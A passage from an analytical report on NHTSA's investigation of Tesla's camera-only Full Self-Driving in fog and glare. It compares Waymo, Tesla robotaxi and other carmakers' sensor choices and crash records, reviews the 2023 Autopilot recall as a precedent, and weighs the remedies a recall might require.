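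The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 expected at the human rate. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 73 compared with 139 expected. Many of these presumably involved another driver hitting a Waymo from behind, which no sensor on the robotaxi can prevent.

### Errors that extra sensors do not prevent

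On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one of them for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In a related case, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

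California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. Some of its cars had already driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

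The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs the traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. Of Waymo's recent problems, this one most resembles the alleged defect in FSD, because the car seems to have kept going after it lost sight of the officer.

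The number of vehicles recalled is uncertain. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871.

NHTSA is also checking whether an earlier Waymo recall worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was on all its cars. Waymo had reported no collisions in its recall filing.

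The cars very probably detected the buses, since they drove past without hitting them. The failure was more likely in recognising the flashing lights, whose colour only a camera can see, or in deciding to stop. In the closed lanes, too, the cars seem to have avoided the objects around them without recognising that the lanes were closed. The same weakness had already led Waymo to recall 672 cars in 2024, after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix because the software had underestimated the damage that hitting a pole would do.

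Some hazards are hidden from both cameras and lidar, neither of which can see through an SUV. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened investigations. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact.

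None of these cases involves an allegation that a Waymo failed to detect glare, fog or dust. That counts slightly in favour of Waymo's design, but the company has only a few thousand cars on selected city streets, while the Tesla investigation covers 3.2 million cars that people can drive almost anywhere.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service seems to offer a direct test of cameras against Waymo's three types of sensor. Tesla launched it in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. It began running cars without monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company.

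On 3 September, Tesla added the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes it as having no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Like the Model Y robotaxis, it has no lidar. Loynds (2026) noted in November, in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, that Tesla had also dropped its 11 pm curfew in Austin and was offering rides 24 hours a day in every city it serves.

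The size of the fleet is unclear. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA put it at about 1,000 cars in October, counting both models. But in September the agency had given the same estimate for the Cybercab alone, when Tesla was using only "a small number" of them. Lambert suspects that NHTSA counted cars Tesla had registered for the service in Texas, many of which may not carry passengers. In June, people who track the service found only a few dozen active cars.

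Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 19 with a safety monitor on board and 24 without one. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. In July, Tesla reported only 380,000 paid miles without a monitor, according to The Standard, so most of the driverless miles were recent.

Many of the crashes were minor. Tesla's cars hit poles and dumpsters, drove into a pothole at 5 mph, and touched an SUV at 0.4 mph. In another crash, a driver rear-ended a Tesla. Eight of the crashes involved Cybercabs, four of which had a person supervising.

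Reports disagree about the injuries in Cybercab crashes. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that led to hospital treatment for a minor injury. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that both injury crashes happened at high speed with test drivers on board, and that the driverless cars were going no faster than about 5 mph in their four crashes.

In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was driving the car. In four of these, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took over. Motorhead found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The five crashes are poor evidence of how well the software drives with cameras, but they suggest that it sometimes gets stuck.

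A petition to NHTSA also accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding through active school zones. The agency counts four incidents and no crashes, and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Radar would not help the cars obey this traffic rule, just as it didn't help Waymo's cars stop for school buses.

### Why the crash rates can't be set side by side

Twenty-four crashes in nearly 2 million miles is about one every 83,000 miles. When Tesla had 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, Fortune (2026) reported that the cars crashed at four times the human rate by Tesla's own benchmark and eight times by one based on NHTSA figures. Tesla says its average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, while the NHTSA-based benchmark was one crash every 500,000 miles.

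Both comparisons probably make the robotaxis look worse than they are, because their operators must report even minor bumps. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 60% of crashes that damage only property. Of the Waymo collisions with vehicles or objects that the company analysed, 41% changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, a bump that few drivers would call the police about.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids this problem because both must follow the same reporting rules. But the two services cover different streets at different times, and Tesla's early miles were driven with a monitor who could prevent crashes. In early 2026, Tesla still withheld its crash descriptions, while Waymo and Zoox often provided more detail, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes*. Some of those descriptions have since become public.

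Tesla has also driven too few miles without monitors to establish a reliable injury rate. If its driverless cars had one injury crash in 2 million miles, the rate would be 0.5 per million miles, slightly below Waymo's 0.71, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 2.8. Serious crashes are even rarer. At the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, 0.17 per million miles, a fleet would have a 71% chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious crash. These numbers would be too uncertain to show whether Tesla's cars are much safer or much more dangerous than Waymo's.

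### Radar and lidar in privately owned cars

Other carmakers' driver-assistance systems are more comparable to FSD because they also have to work in cars that ordinary people can afford and drive wherever they like.

Mercedes-Benz has sold both a system with lidar and one without. Its Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road. It combines lidar, radar, cameras, microphones for detecting sirens, and a wheel-well sensor for detecting water on the road. Mercedes restricted it to approved motorways, in good weather and daylight. Its top speed was 40 mph in the US. In Germany, Mercedes raised the top speed to 95 km/h (59 mph) in 2025.

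When conditions go beyond these limits, Drive Pilot gives the driver about ten seconds to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop. At 95 km/h it travels about 264 metres in ten seconds, so it must be able to keep driving safely after detecting that conditions are too bad. This is a strong reason for a second kind of sensor. When FSD disengages, by contrast, the driver has to steer at once.

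Mercedes' newer MB.Drive Assist Pro is a Level 2 system that can drive in cities under the driver's supervision, much like FSD. It uses ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. In January 2026, German press reports said Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs, and offer the Level 2 system instead.

Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, plans to add lidar. Its second-generation R1 models have 11 cameras and five radars. In December 2025, Rivian extended its hands-free driving to about 3.5 million miles of roads in the US and Canada, though drivers must still watch the road. At the same time, it announced that its smaller R2 model would get a lidar from the end of 2026, as part of its plan to let drivers take their eyes off the road.

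The Chinese carmaker BYD varies its sensors by price. When it introduced its God's Eye driver-assistance systems in February 2025, the most expensive version had three lidars and the middle one had one. The basic version, for cheaper cars, had no lidar but had five radars and twelve cameras.

These companies seem to treat radar as basic equipment, and lidar as a way to reach higher automation or as an extra for expensive cars. General Motors fits this pattern, with plans to use lidar, radar and cameras in a system that will let drivers look away from the road, starting with a Cadillac in 2028.

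### Carmakers that dropped lidar

Volvo once presented lidar as central to safety. It made a roof-mounted lidar standard on its electric EX90 and planned to use it for unsupervised driving. In late 2025, it removed the lidar from 2026 models. Volvo said it wanted to limit supply-chain risk and blamed its supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet contractual obligations. Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection that December.

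Volvo's decision is weak evidence that lidar is unnecessary, because Volvo would not have needed to blame a supplier if it had concluded that cameras were enough. But it kept selling the EX90 without lidar, so it evidently thought the car was safe enough for supervised driving with its remaining radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors.

Xpeng, a Chinese electric carmaker, is a better example for Tesla because it gave up lidar by choice. It was an early user of lidar in mass-produced cars, but launched the P7+ without it in November 2024. Its managers have argued that its driving software learns from video and that lidar data add little to this training. Dropping lidar also saves money. Tesla makes similar arguments about training and cost.

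Xpeng also changed its cameras. It promoted a new type of pixel, called LOFIC, that has an extra store for electric charge. When strong light fills the main part of the pixel, the surplus charge flows into this store and the pixel can keep measuring. The pixel therefore saturates at a higher brightness, which better processing can't achieve. It doesn't help with fog.

The P7+ kept its radar and ultrasonic sensors, however, so Xpeng's "pure vision" was not camera-only like Tesla's. Xpeng has been bolder with its robotaxi, which it said in November 2025 relies on vision without lidar. The robotaxi is too new to have a crash record to compare with Waymo's.

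The trend away from lidar supports Tesla's view that lidar isn't essential for supervised driving. It gives much less support to removing radar, which Volvo, Xpeng and Mercedes all kept in the cars they sell without lidar. But radar doesn't guarantee that a car will warn its driver in time. None of these carmakers has published tests of how quickly its system detects that the cameras have lost their view, so their systems may have a problem similar to the one NHTSA suspects in FSD.

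### The systems compared

The table gives each company's stated approach to poor visibility, which may differ from how its cars perform on the road.

| System | Level | Main sensors | Stated behaviour in fog or glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | 2 | Cameras | Detects the loss of view and alerts the driver, or disengages; NHTSA is investigating whether this works in time |
| Tesla robotaxi | 4 | Cameras | Tesla may limit or suspend service in bad weather |
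| Waymo, sixth generation | 4 | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars | Car stops somewhere safe if conditions exceed its limits; Waymo can suspend service |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (dropped from the revised S-Class in 2026) | 3 | Cameras, radar, lidar | Available only in good weather; gives the driver about ten seconds to take over, then stops |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro | 2 | 10 cameras, 5 radars | Driver must supervise and take over |
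| Rivian R1, second generation | 2 | 11 cameras, 5 radars | Driver must supervise and take over |
| Volvo EX90, from model year 2026 | 2 | Cameras, radar | Driver must supervise and take over |
| Xpeng P7+ | 2 | Cameras, radar | Driver must supervise and take over |

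## The 2023 Autopilot recall as a precedent

NHTSA has compared Tesla with its rivals before, in its investigation of Autopilot. That case reached an engineering analysis (EA22002) and led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. It is the closest precedent for the visibility case, partly because NHTSA later doubted that the recall had worked.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

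Autopilot combines Autosteer with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the system in August 2021, after eleven crashes involving parked emergency vehicles. When it upgraded the case in June 2022, it broadened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case. They set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups.

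| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows that the crashes the agency set aside included 75 involving FSD Beta, one of them fatal. So the agency knew of these FSD crashes before it opened the visibility case.

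For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which suggested that the checks were too weak.

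NHTSA also tested other carmakers' Level 2 systems. These let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed automatically, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on driver attention with a system that did so much of the driving.

NHTSA based its finding on what happened in individual crashes rather than on a crash rate. Tesla mostly received automatic data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

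### A recall without agreement

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings from 16 October to 4 December 2023. On 5 December, Tesla decided on a recall "in the interest of resolving" the case, but "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed on 12 December. The report nonetheless states that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" and puts the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100%.

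The remedy was an over-the-air update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- an optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull instead of two, and turns off cruise control as well as Autosteer if the driver steers by accident, so that the car slows noticeably;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on;
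- a one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available;
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

None of these changes made the car better at detecting obstacles, and drivers could still use Autopilot away from the highways Tesla had designed it for.

The update reached the cars quickly. Tesla had remedied 90% of them by its first quarterly report in May 2024 and 98.8% by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

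### NHTSA's doubts about the remedy

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. All three types of crash had happened again.

Even a good remedy would not prevent every crash, so the twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall do not show that this one failed. That is between four and five a month, compared with about 17 a month from August 2022 to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types. The drop does not prove that the remedy worked, though, because some cars got the update late and NHTSA's count was preliminary.

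NHTSA tested the old and new software at its research centre in Ohio with the camera that watches the driver obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The agency also objected that owners had to turn on the one-pull setting themselves and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation.

NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

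To measure the update's effect, NHTSA asked for weekly mileage with and without it, the number of warnings drivers received, and any prediction Tesla had made of how many crashes each change would prevent. Tesla's first answer arrived on 1 July 2024, but the company claimed that all of it was confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). The agency extended the deadline for seven other answers to 28 August in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024). NHTSA (2024) then allowed another week for the attachments to one of them.

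By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query, NHTSA had not announced a result.

### What carries over to the visibility case

| | Autopilot | FSD in poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation opened | August 2021 | October 2024 |
| Engineering analysis opened | June 2022 | March 2026 |
| Recall | December 2023 | None by early December 2026 |
| Crashes at the start | 11 | 4 |
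| Crashes behind the case | 467 | 9, with 6 more incidents to assess |
| Fatal crashes | 13 | 1 |

Tesla filed the Autopilot recall 18 months after regulators upgraded their investigation. At the same pace, a visibility recall would come in September 2027, though one case is weak evidence for a forecast.

The visibility investigation involves nine crashes, far fewer than the 467 in the Autopilot case, but that case shows that NHTSA can find a defect without a reliable crash rate if the same failure recurs in the logs. The agency can't simply reuse its best measurement from the Autopilot crashes, which was how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, because in fog or low sun an attentive driver may not have seen it either. NHTSA needs to measure how long the cameras had lost their view before the alert came, and then show that an earlier alert would have given the driver a real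 chance to slow down.

The precedent weakens Tesla's likely defence that the driver is always responsible. Tesla said the same about Autopilot in its recall report, but NHTSA still treated foreseeable misuse as part of the defect.

The agency also seems to have learned from the weak remedy. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each change to the visibility software. It asked for the same figures in 2024, but only after closing the Autopilot analysis. This time it can examine them before Tesla proposes a recall.

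### What the law allows and what seems likely

The law allows NHTSA to close the case, or the case can lead to a recall with a software or hardware remedy. If there is a defect, every affected car needs a remedy, but the manufacturer normally chooses the repair. NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether the remedy is adequate and order specific action if it isn't. It doesn't need to require radar, for example, if a software change would remove the unreasonable risk.

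Koopman's criticism concerned Autopilot, but it suggests that Tesla will offer a small remedy, if any, in the visibility investigation. Tesla's other cases also suggest a software fix. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed an engineering analysis of power steering in June 2026, after Tesla had recalled about 376,000 cars and fixed them over the air.

### Closure without a recall

NHTSA can close the visibility case without proving that FSD is safe if it concludes that the evidence does not justify going further, perhaps because Tesla's updates have reduced the risk. It closed the Smart Summon case, which covered nearly 2.6 million cars, after such updates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The phantom-braking case also ended "without a manufacturer action", in NHTSA's words, and involved no known crashes.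 Closing the visibility case would be harder to justify because someone died.

Drivers could still use the system as much as before. To check whether closing the investigation was right, NHTSA could have Tesla run the recorded camera data from the crashes through the current software and note when it gives an alert. Counting complaints would be a poor substitute, because drivers can't easily notice that a warning is missing.

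### A software recall

For a recall, NHTSA would need evidence that alerts came late or not at all, and that this created an unreasonable risk. The remedy could be to warn drivers earlier, lower the car's speed or block FSD in poor visibility.

An earlier warning would inconvenience drivers the least, apart from causing more false alarms. It is also the weakest of these remedies, because many drivers in the Autopilot crashes didn't react to a hazard that had been visible for five seconds.

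Lowering the speed protects inattentive drivers too, but it makes trips longer. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, driving at 45 mph instead of 65 adds about four minutes to a 10-mile stretch. Tesla already has experience with this approach, since Autosteer may "restrict speed" when conditions limit it, according to the company's 2023 recall report.

Blocking FSD has the greatest drawbacks. In the earlier invented example, where visibility is poor 1% of the time, the strict detector would block FSD for about 1.2% of driving time and the sensitive one for 2.9%. A block during a trip would also force the driver to take over, which the car can avoid by not starting FSD in fog.

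NHTSA could test any of these remedies by driving cars with the old and new software through the same artificial fog, dust and glare, and timing the alert and the change in speed. If the new software passed all 30 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. Recorded drives would add cases more cheaply, but NHTSA should use weather records to choose them, because Tesla's own labels could leave out the fog that its software missed.

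Crash counts would take too long to show whether a remedy works. There were nine crashes between November 2023 and March 2026, or about four a year, so even if a remedy did nothing, there would be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in the next year. Tesla could find out faster by sending the update to a random half of the cars first, then comparing how often drivers in each half got a timely alert in the same weather.

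NHTSA would also have to repeat the tests after later updates, because Tesla can change a threshold over the air as easily as it changed Autopilot's attention checks. The remedy should be on by default, and drivers shouldn't be able to turn it off.

### A remedy for newer cars only

Tesla might offer its glare remedy only to cars with newer cameras or computers. That would be enough only if older cars got a different remedy or NHTSA found that they did not have the defect. The agency would need test results for each hardware version. In the Autopilot case, it found the same pattern of crashes across all versions but accepted a recall in which the exact changes depended on each car's equipment.

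The likely compromise is that older cars would lose FSD in conditions newer ones could handle. An owner who commutes west at sunset could lose it on most clear evenings for part of the year. Many owners would object, since they paid for the same feature. Tesla has been reluctant to discuss older cars. On its October 2026 earnings call, it skipped a question about Hardware 3 upgrades that was among shareholders' top five (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

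A fair test would expose each hardware version to the same glare. Outdoors, the cars would have to follow each other closely, because the sun moves by its own width in about two minutes. A test with a bright lamp in a test hall would be easier to repeat.

### New hardware

To insist on new cameras or radar, NHTSA would have to show that no software remedy was adequate. That is difficult as long as Tesla can block FSD in poor visibility. The best argument for new hardware would be evidence that the cameras cannot reliably detect poor visibility, because then the block wouldn't work either. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list the conditions that FSD cannot recognise, so Tesla's answer could provide that evidence.

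Even then, Tesla would have alternatives. A car can calculate when the sun will be low ahead from the time, its position and its direction, and it could make FSD unavailable then without relying on its cameras. Tesla could use weather data in a similar way for widespread fog, but not for a sudden cloud of dust.

New sensors could eventually make FSD available in more conditions, but owners would have to wait for a garage appointment, perhaps with FSD restricted in the meantime. If Tesla could refit 5,000 cars a day, 3.2 million would take about 21 months. Testing the new sensor would mean driving the same car through the same fog with the sensor on and off, and comparing how far away the car detects a stopped vehicle, how early it warns the driver and how often it brakes unnecessarily.
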